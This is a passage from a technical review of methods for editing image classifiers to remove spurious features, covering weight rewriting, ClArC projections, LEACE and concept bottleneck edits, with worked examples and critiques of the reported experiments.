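The manual exclusions limit the result further. Santurkar and colleagues removed by hand the combinations of class, concept and style that made a picture hard to recognise even for a person. Nobody could expect an edit to fix these cases, but the exclusions also remove some classes for which the altered concept may be essential, where the new rule might do harm. The scores therefore measure how well an edit works where someone wants it, and the test of ordinary accuracy has to detect most of the damage elsewhere.

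### Which parts of the edit matter

Fine-tuning and the edit differ in their objectives and in how freely they can change the weights, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. Santurkar and colleagues therefore also varied parts of their method separately.

The edit was less effective, in the target class and in the others, when it was not restricted to a single direction. When all its weights can change, a layer can fit three exemplars in many ways, most of which may not work on a new image. Copying activations instead of training on labels therefore does not fully explain why the edit succeeds.

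*Edit at your own risk* provides more evidence that the restriction matters. Its direct low-rank method also allows only a small number of directions, but doesn't use the matrix C. The researchers concluded that much of the effectiveness of rewriting comes from the restriction alone. The direction C⁻¹d, which is the least disruptive in theory, may therefore matter less than the derivation suggests. It may still help on unfamiliar images, since the low-rank method did worse than rewriting when the researchers corrupted the altered test images.

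Santurkar and colleagues unexpectedly got better results when they compared activations over the whole image instead of only at the masked positions. They suspect that the wider comparison works as a safeguard. Where the two pictures of an exemplar are the same, the target is roughly what the layer already outputs, so the comparison discourages changes there.

This makes the edit easier to use but harder to interpret. If the whole image also determines d, the main direction of the keys, that direction will represent the car and the street as well as the wooden wheel. The edit could still work, but that would be weaker evidence that d is the network's representation of the wheel.

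The advantage of deeper layers in VGG16 does not carry over to every task. *Edit at your own risk* reports that fine-tuning single layers of CLIP to recognise house numbers gave worse results for later layers than for earlier ones, and concludes that the best layer depends on the task.

### How much data an edit needs

Santurkar and colleagues describe their approach as requiring "virtually no additional data collection". This is true of the exemplars, since one pair was enough for each test on real photographs. But the approach also requires choosing a layer and a step size, which is how far each round of optimisation moves the weights. In the synthetic test, they chose both by measuring accuracy on validation images from many classes.

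The validation images contain information that the exemplars lack. For example, a validation set with wooden-wheeled trucks shows which layer to edit for the change to work on trucks, which can't be determined from three exemplars of cars with wooden wheels. The final scores come from separate images, so this selection doesn't invalidate them, but they describe an edit made with far more data than three pairs. Since anyone with the validation images could also train on them, fine-tuning on the exemplars and validation images together would be a more demanding comparison.

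The step size is also difficult to guess. In preliminary tests for *Edit at your own risk*, workable values ranged from 0.00001 for some kinds of fine-tuning to 100 for some rewriting and low-rank edits. The results of rewriting varied noticeably with the random starting point, so the researchers ran each edit about ten times and kept the run with the best validation accuracy. Someone with a single exemplar and no validation images would have no obvious way to identify a good run.

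Santurkar and colleagues answer this objection with the snow and iPod tests on real photographs, for which they used settings from the synthetic study without tuning them on the photographs. The snow result in particular shows that settings chosen on computer-altered images can work on real ones. Both kinds of fine-tuning also took their settings from the synthetic study, so the edit had no advantage in this respect.

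For snow, however, moving from synthetic to real images was a small step. The synthetic study covered VGG classifiers trained on ImageNet, and its example alterations included snow-covered roads. It is less clear that the same settings would suit a network or concept unlike those in the study. The method avoids collecting new photographs of the unusual case, which can be the hardest part, but it still requires a labelled collection, a segmentation network that can find the concept and a realistic way to alter it.

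### Edited classifiers on corrupted images

*Edit at your own risk* uses its own version of the method to test whether edited networks handle poor images as well as unedited ones do. It covers 136 test cases, built from 17 concepts and 8 styles, with edits to VGG16 and a vision transformer. The tests apply 19 kinds of image corruption, such as blur and simulated weather, at five strengths.

All the editing methods made the networks less accurate on corrupted ImageNet pictures, and the edits themselves worked less well when the altered pictures were also corrupted. For VGG16, the researchers compared rewriting with a form of local fine-tuning that also tries to reproduce the original image's activations. Rewriting lost less accuracy on corrupted ImageNet pictures at every strength. Because the two methods share an aim, this comparison isolates the effect of how the weights are allowed to change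 better than the comparison with label-based fine-tuning does.

The same researchers found a simple way to weaken an edit after making it. If W holds the original weights and W′ the edited ones, the network can use

(1 − α)W + αW′

with α anywhere between 0 and 1. On the snow task, raising α generally improved accuracy on snowy vehicles and lowered it on ordinary ImageNet images. A person can therefore choose how much ordinary accuracy to give up without repeating the edit. This worked for local fine-tuning and for direct low-rank edits to VGG16.

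The study has several weaknesses, most of which the researchers point out. Their program subtracted the mean from the keys before computing C, which the original method doesn't do. They expected this to have little effect, because normalisation steps in or near the edited layers keep the means small, but they had not yet checked. Another weakness is that the exemplars came from the ImageNet validation images, and the test used corrupted copies of those same images. This overlap probably had little influence, because an edit used only 0.215% of the images on average.

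A more important difference is that the exemplars included every class in the validation set, so the study could not show whether an edit made with cars carries over to trucks. The researchers call this an open question for their own low-rank and single-layer methods. The evidence for rewriting still comes mainly from the experiments of Santurkar and colleagues, though they have published their code and data.

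### Planted features

Other researchers have tested edits on features that they planted in the training data, so they know what the network has learned and can add or remove those features. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) uses a ResNet18 trained on small images in ten classes, with a blue square added to half of the training images of aeroplanes. Adding the square to test images lowered the network's accuracy from 89% to 37%.

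The researchers used ten pairs of images, with and without the square, to find the parts of the network responsible for its effect. Switching off 25 components, or 1% of the total, raised accuracy on images with the square to 84% and changed accuracy on images without it by no more than 1%. This method removes parts of the network instead of changing how they respond, but the result confirms that a few pairs can be enough to correct a dependence on one feature.

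Yang and colleagues corrected such dependences with a single pair of corrupted and clean images, without requiring anyone to mark the patch exactly. After the edit, maps of the image regions that influenced the prediction resembled those for the clean image. A planted square is an easy case, though, because it looks the same in every picture and has no valid connection with the class. Snow is harder because its appearance varies and it is a legitimate clue for some classes.

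### Vision transformers

Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and use a mechanism called attention to pass information between them. Rewriting methods usually edit the fully connected layers that follow each attention step. Attention makes it harder to isolate a concept, because the vector at a wheel's position can contain information from anywhere in the image.

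*Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers* tests edits that start from one misclassified image and its correct label. The researchers collected 2,354 photographs in 16 groups of similar errors, such as volleyball scenes that the network labels "basketball". They added 1,952 computer-generated images, some in the style of oil paintings and some with stage lighting. After each edit, they tested the network on that image, the rest of its group and a set of unrelated images.

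Most ImageNet validation images are so easy to classify that an edit is unlikely to change their labels, so the researchers selected the 2,071 unrelated images by looking for ones on which the network was close to choosing a different class. Overall ImageNet accuracy, which Santurkar and colleagues use for their 0.25% limit, is therefore a lenient test of collateral damage.

Most methods corrected the single image nearly every time, but correcting the rest of the group without disturbing unrelated images was much harder. ROME, a related method for language models, did poorly in these experiments. This may be partly because the researchers applied it to the last of the network's twelve blocks, although their own search had found that blocks 8 to 10 gave the best balance for fine-tuning.

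The proposed method trains a second network to select which weights to fine-tune for a given error. It gave the best balance between correcting predictions on similar images and preserving predictions on others. Selecting weights at random worked clearly worse once the edit changed fewer than 1.65% of the network's parameters. Using two or three images from a group instead of one improved the results further.

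The same paper criticises the method of Santurkar and colleagues for requiring too much knowledge in advance. The user has to know which concept causes the error, where it is in the image and which familiar concept should replace it. Supplying only an image and a label requires none of this knowledge, but it specifies the correction less precisely. The label "volleyball" doesn't show whether the ball, the court or the players misled the network. An exemplar takes more work to make because it has to show which of these caused the error.

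In 2026, work on editing vision networks has moved towards practical repairs. *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?* (2026) tests an AI agent that diagnoses and repairs faults that arise in deployment, such as a change in how software resizes images or handles colour. With some exceptions, the agent recovered far more performance than generic remedies on classifiers and a segmentation network when the faults were outside a prepared library. On an object detector, it repaired only two kinds of fault. Such faults can affect every image, so these results provide little evidence about edits to a single concept.

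*X-Edit* (2026) is closer to the rewriting method. It corrects errors in medical vision transformers with a closed formula and limits the weight change to a null space, the set of directions in which the keys to be preserved have no component. The edited layer's output for those keys therefore stays exactly the same. The researchers report reliable corrections without the network forgetting what it had learned. As with the matrix C, keys outside the sample are not protected.

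## Removing a concept direction from the activations

A weight edit makes a layer process one concept as another. Often there is no concept to substitute, and the aim is to stop the classifier from relying on a feature such as a watermark or a ruler. One can then take the feature's concept vector at some layer and make the later layers insensitive to it. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) introduced two such methods, together called Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC). An artifact, in that paper, is a spurious feature that appears mainly in the images of one class.

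### Three ways to make a classifier insensitive to a vector

Every ClArC method starts with a unit-length concept vector v and two sets of images, one with the artifact and one without. Both sets should come from the same class. Delzer and Bender explain that an artifact appears alongside the valid features of its class, so negative images from other classes would give a vector that mixes the artifact with those features.

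Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) changes the activations while the classifier runs:

1. Compute z, the mean activation of the images without the artifact.
2. Insert an operation g after the chosen layer: g(a) = a − [v · (a − z)] v.
3. Leave all the weights as they are.

The number in square brackets is the distance between a and z along v. Subtracting that much of v sets every image's value along v to that of an average image without the artifact. The components at right angles to v stay the same. For example, if v is (1, 0) and z is (0.5, 2), the activations (3, 1) become (0.5, 1).

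If only one linear step follows, with weights w and bias b, the new score is w′ · a + b′, where

w′ = w − (v · w)v and b′ = b + (v · w)(v · z)

The new weights are at right angles to v, so the score can no longer depend on it.

Augmentative ClArC (A-ClArC) instead adds the artifact's direction to the activations of randomly chosen images from all classes and continues training the later layers. Since the artifact now appears in every class, it no longer helps to predict any of them. The earlier layers stay frozen, because retraining them could change the direction that represents the artifact.

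A linear classifier with squared errors shows what this training does. Suppose each image receives the difference-of-means vector d with a probability of one half, regardless of its class. The bias can absorb the average shift, but the random part remains, and it increases the expected error by

¼ (w · d)²

Training therefore penalises any weight along d.

Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC), which Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues proposed in *From Hope to Safety* (2023), applies such a penalty directly. It fine-tunes the classifier to minimise

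L(y, h(a)) + λ (∇h(a) · v)²

L is the usual classification error, and the second bracket contains the concept sensitivity. Squaring it penalises positive and negative sensitivity alike, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. When h is linear, its gradient is w and the penalty is λ(w · v)².

In the linear case, all three methods push the weights towards a right angle with v. P-ClArC involves no training, so the classifier cannot learn to rely more on valid features. Anders and colleagues therefore do not expect it to improve generalisation, but value it for giving a fairer estimate of how well the classifier does without the artifact. The other two methods require fine-tuning, during which the later layers can adapt. With RR-ClArC, however, a longer step along v may still change the score in a non-linear network, because the method penalises the slope only at the activations of the training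 images. The projection does not have this weakness.

Whether P-ClArC also needs fine-tuning depends on how the artifact is distributed across the classes. Delzer and Bender point out that if only one class contains it, the original classifier already separates artifact-free images properly, and the projection moves the activations of all images into the region where it does so. But if, for example, one class mostly has red backgrounds and the other mostly blue ones, fixing every image at the value for blue would make the first class look like the second, and the later layers would have to learn a new boundary.

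### The ImageNet experiments

Anders and colleagues first had to find which artifacts a VGG16 trained on ImageNet relied on. They used Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which computes a heatmap for each image in a class, showing how much each pixel contributed to the class score, and then clusters similar heatmaps. An unusually distinct cluster may mean that the classifier recognises those images differently from the rest of the class.

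The clusters revealed a watermark in pictures of garbage trucks and a grey border around mountain bikes. Many of the laptop pictures showed the same digitally drawn lid from the same angle, with different designs printed on it. For "stole", a kind of shawl, the classifier had learned to use the heads of shop mannequins.

A person still had to decide which clusters were artifacts. For "swimming trunks", the two most distinct of the 32 clusters contained valid pictures. The third most distinct showed bare upper bodies, which often appear with swimming trunks but should not count as evidence of them.

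For the first correction, the researchers applied A-ClArC to the pixels. They cut artifacts out of the affected images, blended them into training images of other classes, and fine-tuned the network for ten epochs on 100 classes. They fine-tuned a control network the same way, but without the added artifacts. To test both networks, they pasted the artifact into every validation image. When the artifact was the cutting pattern of a jigsaw puzzle, the control's accuracy collapsed, while the corrected network reached about 50%. The correction also clearly improved accuracy for Chinese characters printed across pictures of cartons, and slightly improved it for mannequin heads. The garbage-truck watermark and two small artifacts near the image edge had little effect on either network, so there was little to correct.

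Cutting and pasting does not suit artifacts that look different in every picture, so the researchers also used separating vectors from a support vector machine at the input and at layers 4 and 10 of VGG16's convolutional part. With A-ClArC, the corrected network did far better than the control on all four artifacts they examined, without losing accuracy on unaltered images. With P-ClArC, the classes' average scores on unaltered images changed by no more than 0.03, on a scale where the largest score for each image has size 1.

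These tests simulated the artifact by adding its vector to the activations, so they used the same vector to create the problem and to solve it. For "stole" at layer 4, adding the mannequin vector lowered the average score of the correct class from 0.91 to 0.48 and raised the score for "stole" from 0.11 to 0.53. With the projection, the scores were 0.87 and 0.11. But the formula for g guarantees most of this recovery. For any number c,

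g(a + cv) = g(a)

because the projection removes whatever multiple of v someone has added. This is true even if v represents nothing of interest.

A VGG16 trained on images of skin lesions had learned to associate coloured band-aids with harmless moles, since only that class contained them. Anders and colleagues built a band-aid vector from raw pixels. Adding it to the images lowered the average probability of "mole" to 0.00, so the vector clearly did not represent what the network took as evidence for moles. Projecting the vector out nevertheless raised the average probability of the correct class from 0.38 to 0.83. The researchers acknowledge that this recovery alone isn't sufficient evidence, and they also examined heatmaps. These were much more convincing at layer 10, where the projection reduced the influence of the band-aids and increased that of the moles.

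A test on handwritten digits avoids this circularity because the researchers changed the images themselves. They coloured 20% of one digit's training images, and the network learned to use the colour. When they coloured the test images too, P-ClArC improved accuracy and random vectors lowered it considerably, so the improvement came from the particular direction they removed.

### Why the best layer differs by artifact

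The jigsaw pattern was easiest to correct at the input and the mannequin heads at layer 10. Anders and colleagues attribute this difference to the complexity of the artifacts. A cutting pattern or a border changes much the same pixels in nearly the same way in every image, so one direction can describe the change. Later layers respond less to exact positions, which blurs this kind of pattern. Mannequin heads appear in different places and poses, so they have no common direction in the pixels, but the later layers respond to them more uniformly.

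The heatmaps for P-ClArC mostly agree, although its best layers tended to be somewhat deeper. The laptop lid was easier to remove at layer 4 than at the input. At layer 10, the projection also reduced the influence of the designs printed on the lid.

For one artifact, the best layer depended on which feature one wanted to remove. The pictures of stoles with rounded corners all showed the same person in the same blue stole, so no set of examples could separate the corners from the stole. The projection mainly removed the corners at layer 4 and the blue stole at layer 10.

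This advice is useful for choosing which layer to try first, but the evidence is limited. The researchers compared only three layers, judged each artifact's complexity by eye, and chose the best layer from the added vectors and a few heatmaps. For a coloured pattern on ocarinas, a kind of flute, the numbers improved greatly after A-ClArC, but the heatmaps showed the network still used much of the pattern.

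The vector may also fail outside the class that supplied the examples. Anders and colleagues corrected a network that classified faces as male or female and relied on shirt collars to recognise men. They had to build the vector from pictures of men because few of the women wore collars. For men, the projection at layer 10 mostly affected collars and uncovered ears. For women, it sometimes affected long hair or a pearl necklace as if it were a collar. It corrected 3.1% of the errors on women and turned 0.9% of the correct answers into errors.

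Those percentages are less favourable than they sound, because the network was already right about 94% of the time. If that rate held for women, 1,000 photographs of women would include about 60 errors. The projection would correct two of them and turn eight or nine correct answers into errors. Overall accuracy did fall. That alone does not prove the edit failed, since collars help to predict the label in the test photographs too, but the heatmaps also showed that the edit removed the wrong features.

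### What a projection leaves behind

The two-dimensional example of cars and brightness shows how much the choice of vector matters. Each set has variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.8. The means differ by (2, 0), along the signal direction, but the separating vector is (0.78, −0.62).

If P-ClArC removes the separating vector, the mean difference of (2, 0) loses its component along that vector, which is 1.56. The remaining mean difference is (0.78, 0.98), with length 1.25. The activations now vary only along (0.62, 0.78), with a standard deviation of 1.33 within each set.

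| Vector removed | Remaining distance between the means | Distance in standard deviations | Best accuracy at detecting cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 3.33 | 95% |
| Separating vector | 1.25 | 0.94 | 68% |
| Signal direction | 0 | 0 | 50% |

The third column gives the separation along the best direction still available, and the last column is calculated assuming normal distributions and equal numbers of pictures with and without cars. Removing the separating vector makes cars harder to detect, but more than half of the distance between the means remains, and a later layer could still use it. Fitting a new linear classifier to the edited activations and removing its vector too would eliminate the remaining separation in this example, but it would also erase all other information in the activations, since they have only two dimensions.

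Removing the signal direction takes away all the linear information about cars in one step, but it also sets the first activation, which varied with brightness, to the same value in every image. P-ClArC assumes that artifact-free images hardly vary along v, so removing v would leave them nearly unchanged. Here they have a standard deviation of 1 along the signal direction, compared with 0.47 along the separating vector. Removing the signal direction therefore changes artifact-free images more than removing the separating vector does, even though it is better at removing the concept.

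### Detecting with one vector and subtracting along another

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to reduce this disturbance, called least-squares concept erasure. The method is based on a theorem about when a linear classifier can recover a concept. For a concept that is either present or absent, no linear predictor can do better than one that ignores the activations if and only if the mean activation is the same with and without the concept.

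"Better" here means a lower average convex loss, such as squared error or the losses of logistic regression and support vector machines. With such a loss, replacing a predictor's outputs for a set of pictures with their average never increases the average loss on that set. If both sets have the same mean activation, a linear predictor has the same average output for both, so it can't do better than a constant. If the means differ, the activations correlate with the label, so linear regression has a smaller squared error than any constant.

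This explains the table above. Removing a vector v by projection changes the difference in means from d to d − (v · d)v, which is zero only if v points along d. P-ClArC therefore satisfies the theorem's condition when it uses the difference-of-means vector. With a separating vector, it does so only if that vector also points along d.

The theorem does not cover accuracy, which is not a convex loss. Suppose an activation is 0 in every picture without the concept, and in pictures with the concept it is 1 nine times out of ten and −9 otherwise. Both means are 0, yet a threshold at 0.5 classifies 95% of a balanced set correctly. This example is extreme, and standard training would not find that threshold, but it shows that equal means do not guarantee that the concept has been removed. Non-linear layers may recover even more information about the concept.

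Many edits would make the means equal. LEACE chooses the one with the smallest average squared change to the activations. If μ is the mean of all activations and Σ their covariance matrix, the edit is

g(a) = a − [s · (a − μ) / (s · d)] d, where s = Σ⁻¹d

The fraction estimates how much of the concept an image contains, using the separating vector s. The edit then subtracts that amount along the difference-of-means vector d. Rewriting a layer's weights also uses one vector for detection and another for the change.

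In the car example, s points along (1, −0.8) and d along (1, 0). The formula leaves the second activation alone and replaces the first by

μ₁ + 0.8(a₂ − μ₂)

which is the best linear guess at the first activation from the second. If half the pictures show cars, the average squared change is 1.36. Setting the first activation to its overall mean would give 2.

LEACE doesn't preserve more information than that simpler edit, because both results depend only on the second activation. But with LEACE, bright pictures still have high values on both activations, as they did before. The later layers have learned to work with activations like these, so they should be less likely to make mistakes. Belrose and colleagues tested the method on language models, so how much this helps an image classifier is an open question.

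The guarantee also applies only to the population used to compute the means and covariances. For example, a collar vector computed from pictures of men can equalise the means for men with and without collars but leave a difference between the means for women with and without them.

### Corrections on skin lesions and hand X-rays

Pahde and colleagues compared the separating vector with the signal direction in RR-ClArC, the version with the penalty. The linear case suggests that the signal direction should work better, because weights at right angles to it cannot respond to the concept, while weights at right angles to the separating vector can still respond to the remaining mean difference of 1.25.

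The researchers had trained networks on timestamped melanoma pictures and brightened hand X-rays. To correct these networks, they trained each one for ten more epochs with the penalty. They used validation images to choose λ from values between 100,000 and 5 billion. They then tested the networks on images without the artifact and on images that all contained it.

Each cell of the table gives accuracy without the artifact, then with it.

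| Network and artifact | No correction | Support vector machine | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, timestamp | 0.82 / 0.28 | 0.81 / 0.36 | 0.80 / 0.69 |
| VGG16, brightness | 0.78 / 0.50 | 0.69 / 0.70 | 0.78 / 0.75 |
| ResNet-18, timestamp | 0.84 / 0.54 | 0.82 / 0.59 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| ResNet-18, brightness | 0.76 / 0.48 | 0.74 / 0.73 | 0.75 / 0.67 |

The VGG16 results agree well with the theory. With the difference of means, the model recovered most of the accuracy it had lost to the timestamp, but its accuracy on clean images fell by two percentage points. The share of heatmap relevance on the timestamp fell from 0.62 to 0.26, whereas with the support vector machine it fell only to 0.55. In the X-rays, the separating vector reduced the dependence on brightness but lowered accuracy on clean images by nine points, so a misaligned vector can harm the model even when the correction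 works.

For ResNet-18, removing the difference-of-means direction raised accuracy on images with a timestamp from 0.54 to 0.73, but lowered clean accuracy from 0.84 to 0.76. That drop means about 200 more errors on a test set of about 2,500 images, and is far larger than the 0.25% drop that Santurkar and colleagues allowed for their weight edits. Average accuracy would improve only if at least 30% of the images had a timestamp, compared with 5% for VGG16.

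The heatmaps for ResNet-18 also don't match its accuracy, since the timestamp's relevance fell only from 0.30 to 0.28. Accuracy on altered images is more direct evidence because it shows whether the artifact still changes the prediction. On the X-rays, the support vector machine did better than the difference of means. Pahde and colleagues suspect that other relevant signals correlate with the brightness direction in this network.

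On EfficientNet-B0, a third network, the difference of means again did best on images with the planted artifacts, but the gains were modest, from 0.55 to 0.61 for timestamps and from 0.46 to 0.61 for brightness.

The researchers also corrected for band-aids, rulers and skin markers, which occur naturally in the skin-lesion collection. They automatically cut these artifacts out of photographs and pasted them onto test images. For VGG16, the difference of means raised accuracy from 0.75 to 0.79 on images with band-aids and from 0.72 to 0.79 on images with rulers, but made no difference for skin markers. ResNet-18 hardly relied on band-aids, so no vector changed its accuracy on them. EfficientNet-B0 lost three points on the band-aid images and three on clean ones. Small differences in these tests mean little because the outlines used for cutting were estimates, but the results suggest that correcting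 for an artifact the network barely uses can do more harm than good.

### A comparison with scarce and heavily biased data

Most of the evidence above comes from people who helped develop the methods. Delzer and Bender reimplemented P-ClArC and RR-ClArC and compared them with three alternatives, using little data and an artifact that almost always appeared with its class. They kept this association in the validation images used to choose a layer or a penalty. Earlier studies often had plenty of validation images that broke the association, which makes the methods look easier to use than they are.

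The datasets ranged from artificial images, such as those in Squares, to real photographs, and varied in how complex the valid and spurious features were. Each dataset had two versions, one with the spurious feature distributed symmetrically across the classes and one with it distributed asymmetrically. In CelebA, a collection of faces, the network had to recognise smiles, and a watermark was usually bolder on smiling faces. A heatmap of one unsmiling face showed that the mouth counted towards the right answer and the bold watermark counted against it.

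Two of the alternatives use groups defined by a class and the presence or absence of the artifact, such as smiling faces with a faint watermark. Group Distributionally Robust Optimization (Group DRO) trains the network to reduce the error of whichever group does worst. Deep Feature Reweighting refits the final layer on balanced groups. The third alternative, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), looks for small changes to an image that would reverse the network's decision and adds the altered copies to the training data. For example, if making the watermark fainter changes the prediction from "smiling" to "not smiling", a copy with the faint watermark and the label "smiling" contradicts the rule.

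CFKD improved generalisation most consistently. CFKD and the two ClArC methods, which all use explanations of the network, generally did better than Group DRO and Deep Feature Reweighting. These results support using concept vectors when data are scarce, but they also suggest that changing the images can be more dependable than changing the activations. ClArC has to represent the artifact by a single direction, whereas an altered image contains it in whatever form the network processes it.

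The comparison is not fully independent, because Bender led the earlier work that introduced CFKD. Both researchers also belong to the machine learning group at the Technical University of Berlin, where several of the people behind ClArC worked. Their finding about CFKD in particular would be more convincing if an unconnected group replicated it. Other benchmark studies, which did not include CFKD or RR-ClArC, have sometimes found that ordinary training does as well as the specialised corrections.

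Another advantage of CFKD is that, unlike the other four methods, it needs no group labels. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC need them even to build the vector. Someone has to mark which training images contain the artifact, which is rarely practical for a large collection. Delzer and Bender therefore ran each of these four methods twice, once with the true labels and once with labels from SpRAy. SpRAy's clustering had difficulty with complex features and with very unequal groups. Correction also matters most in those conditions, because a network trained on almost no exceptions to the shortcut can do well by learning only the shortcut.

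When the data contain few exceptions, it is also hard to tell which correction works. P-ClArC requires choosing a layer, and RR-ClArC requires choosing both a layer and a penalty. Both methods also require deciding how to combine activations from different positions in the image. Suppose the validation set contains five smiling faces with a faint watermark. Each face counts for 20 percentage points of that group's accuracy. If one setting gets 60% of such faces right in the long run and another gets 80%, the worse setting will tie or beat the better one about 36% of the time, assuming independent results.

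Average validation accuracy can't replace accuracy on the exceptions, because a network that still follows the watermark can score well on average, and a successful correction may lower that score. Delzer and Bender found that model selection became unreliable for this reason, and they consider the shortage of exceptions a serious obstacle to using any of these methods where safety matters. Collecting even a few dozen more exceptions for validation may therefore help more than a better formula for the vector.

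## Editing a final layer that reads named concepts

Removing a direction from the activations changes the evidence for every class at once. If the final layer uses named concepts, a person can change how much one concept counts towards one class. For example, the concept "dog" could stop counting towards the class "table" but still count towards "kennel". Concept bottleneck models have such a layer, but the original design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) needs training images with concept labels. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou showed in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) how to add the layer to an already trained network.

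### From activations to concept scores

1. Choose a library of concepts and build a vector cᵢ for each. Yuksekgonul and colleagues fitted a support vector machine to 50 pairs of images with and without the concept. With CLIP, they could also use the vector that CLIP computes for the concept's name, which requires no example images.
2. Take the activations a just before the network's last layer and compute a concept score for each vector, sᵢ = (a · cᵢ) / ‖cᵢ‖².
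3. Fit a linear layer that predicts the class from the concept scores alone. A penalty pushes most of its weights to zero, so that each class depends on few concepts.

The score for class k is then Σᵢ wₖᵢsᵢ + bₖ, and setting wₖᵢ to zero removes concept i's effect on that score. P-ClArC removes one direction from the activations and keeps the rest, whereas this method keeps only the directions in the library.

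Replacing a classifier's final layer with one that reads named concepts can lower accuracy a lot. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, accuracy fell from 70.1% to 52.0% with a library of 170 concepts. A hybrid version adds a second linear layer, the residual, which uses the full activations to correct for what the concepts miss. Its accuracy was 68.0%.

### Deleting one weight

Suppose every table in the training pictures had a dog beside it, and the final layer learned these weights:

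| Class | "flat top" | "pillow" | "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 1.0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Bed | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |

A negative concept score counts as evidence that the concept is absent, so a picture without a dog gets a lower score for "table". The next table shows the results for three pictures before and after deleting the weight of 0.8.

| Picture | Concept scores (flat top, pillow, dog) | Bed score | Table score before | After deletion | After rescaling |
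|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table without a dog | 1.0, 0.2, −0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Bed with a dog | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.44 |
| Bed without a dog | 0.8, 0.9, −0.5 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.44 |

The network originally labels the first two pictures wrongly, and the deletion corrects both. The last column shows a variant in which Yuksekgonul and colleagues enlarge the class's remaining positive weights until their total is the same as before the deletion. In this example, they multiply the weight for "flat top" by 1.8. Rescaling is meant to keep a class that has lost a large weight from scoring too low relative to the others. Here the increase is too large, and the network labels both beds as tables.

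### The editing experiments

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested both edits on MetaShift, a collection that groups photographs of an object by what else appears in them. They created the spurious association by, for example, training on photographs of tables with dogs and testing on photographs of tables with cats. The results table gives average accuracy over ten such cases.

| Model | Unedited | Weight deleted | Deleted and rescaled | Fine-tuned |
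|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts only | 65.6% | 68.6% | 75.0% | 85.9% |
| With residual | 65.7% | 67.2% | 71.3% | 86.1% |

Fine-tuning used labelled pictures from the new setting, while the edits used none. For the model with concepts only, deletion and rescaling together achieved almost half the gain from fine-tuning. Deletion alone achieved about a seventh, and in three of the ten cases it slightly lowered accuracy.

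Much of the benefit therefore came from rescaling, which raises the scores of the affected class whether or not the right concept was removed. The individual results differ by multiples of about two percentage points, which suggests that they were measured on only the 50 or so test pictures of that class. If so, they can't show whether the network started to label beds as tables.

A user study gives better evidence on this point. Thirty volunteers, most of whom work in machine learning, each edited models for nine cases. They saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class and deleted the ones they thought would hinder the model in the real world. Nobody told them which concept was spurious or how accurate the model was. On average, they deleted 3.65 concepts and took about 34 seconds per case.

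The 30 volunteers' edits raised average accuracy on the affected class from 62.0% to 71.9%. Deleting the same number of concepts at random lowered it to 60.4%, so the choice of concepts mattered. A search that used the test pictures to find the best deletions reached 74.0%, and fine-tuning reached 82.4%. Every volunteer improved the average, but only eight improved every case.

In the case where beds appeared with dogs in training, accuracy on beds rose from 72.0% to 83.0%, and accuracy over all five classes rose from 86.0% to 87.8%. If the classes are equally large, the gain on beds alone would have raised overall accuracy by 2.2 points instead of 1.8. The other four classes therefore lost about half a point each on average, which is small compared with the gain on beds.

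### Correcting an error by adjusting two weights

Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, applied the idea to ImageNet. They had the language model GPT-3 list features of each class to use as concepts. They then trained a linear map from a ResNet-50's activations to concept scores that follow CLIP's ratings of how well each concept's name fits each image. The resulting model had 4,505 concepts and an accuracy of about 72%, compared with 76% for the original network. Each class had only 25 to 35 non-zero weights in the final layer.

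Oikarinen and colleagues sorted the model's errors into four kinds. Some images had a wrong or ambiguous label, and some classes needed a concept that the library lacked. In other cases, a concept score was wrong. For example, the model mistook a strainer for a bonnet because the score for "a hat" was 2.70. Setting that score to zero corrected the prediction, but only for that image. In the remaining errors, the concept scores looked right, which left the final weights as the cause. The researchers edited these weights as follows.

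1. Find an image with a clear label, plausible concept scores and a wrong prediction. One example was a hamper that the model labelled "shopping basket".
2. Choose a concept that has a high score in this image and matters for the right class but not for the wrong one. Since hampers are more often woven, they chose "made of rope or string".
3. Add Δw to the weight between the concept and the right class, and subtract Δw from its weight for the wrong class.
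4. Count the predictions that change on a validation set.

If the concept score is s, the third step narrows the gap between the two class scores by 2sΔw. To overcome a gap g and leave the right class ahead by a margin m, the change must be

Δw = (g + m) / (2s)

With a gap of 1.0, a margin of 0.5 and a concept score of 2.5, Δw is 0.3.

Five edits changed ten of the layer's 4.5 million weights. They corrected 38 predictions and made 17 correct ones wrong, which raised accuracy from 71.98% to 72.02%. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that the edits involved only ten classes with 500 validation images, so the net gain of 21 correct predictions corresponds to 4.2% of those images. That calculation assumes all the changes fell within the ten classes, but a larger weight for "hamper" could also affect the prediction for a picture of a rope bridge.

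The researchers found these five edits beneficial during a short search, so a new edit would probably do worse on average. They measured the gain on validation images and don't report how many edits they tried and rejected. Even the selected edits introduced nearly one error for every two they corrected.

Choosing a concept by its name also assumes that the name fits. In a later survey, crowd workers looked at the ten highest-scoring images for each concept, and 76% of their ratings agreed that the name described them, compared with 65% for automatically generated names of the original network's activations. Anyone editing the model should therefore look at a concept's top images before trusting its name.

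### Why separating vectors can suit this use

The edit changes a weight and not the activations, so a concept score only has to indicate whether the concept is present, and the vector doesn't need to describe how the concept would change the activations. Pahde and colleagues therefore expect separating vectors to work better here. The final layer can still work if the vector deviates from the signal direction, but it needs an accurate boundary between pictures with and without the concept.

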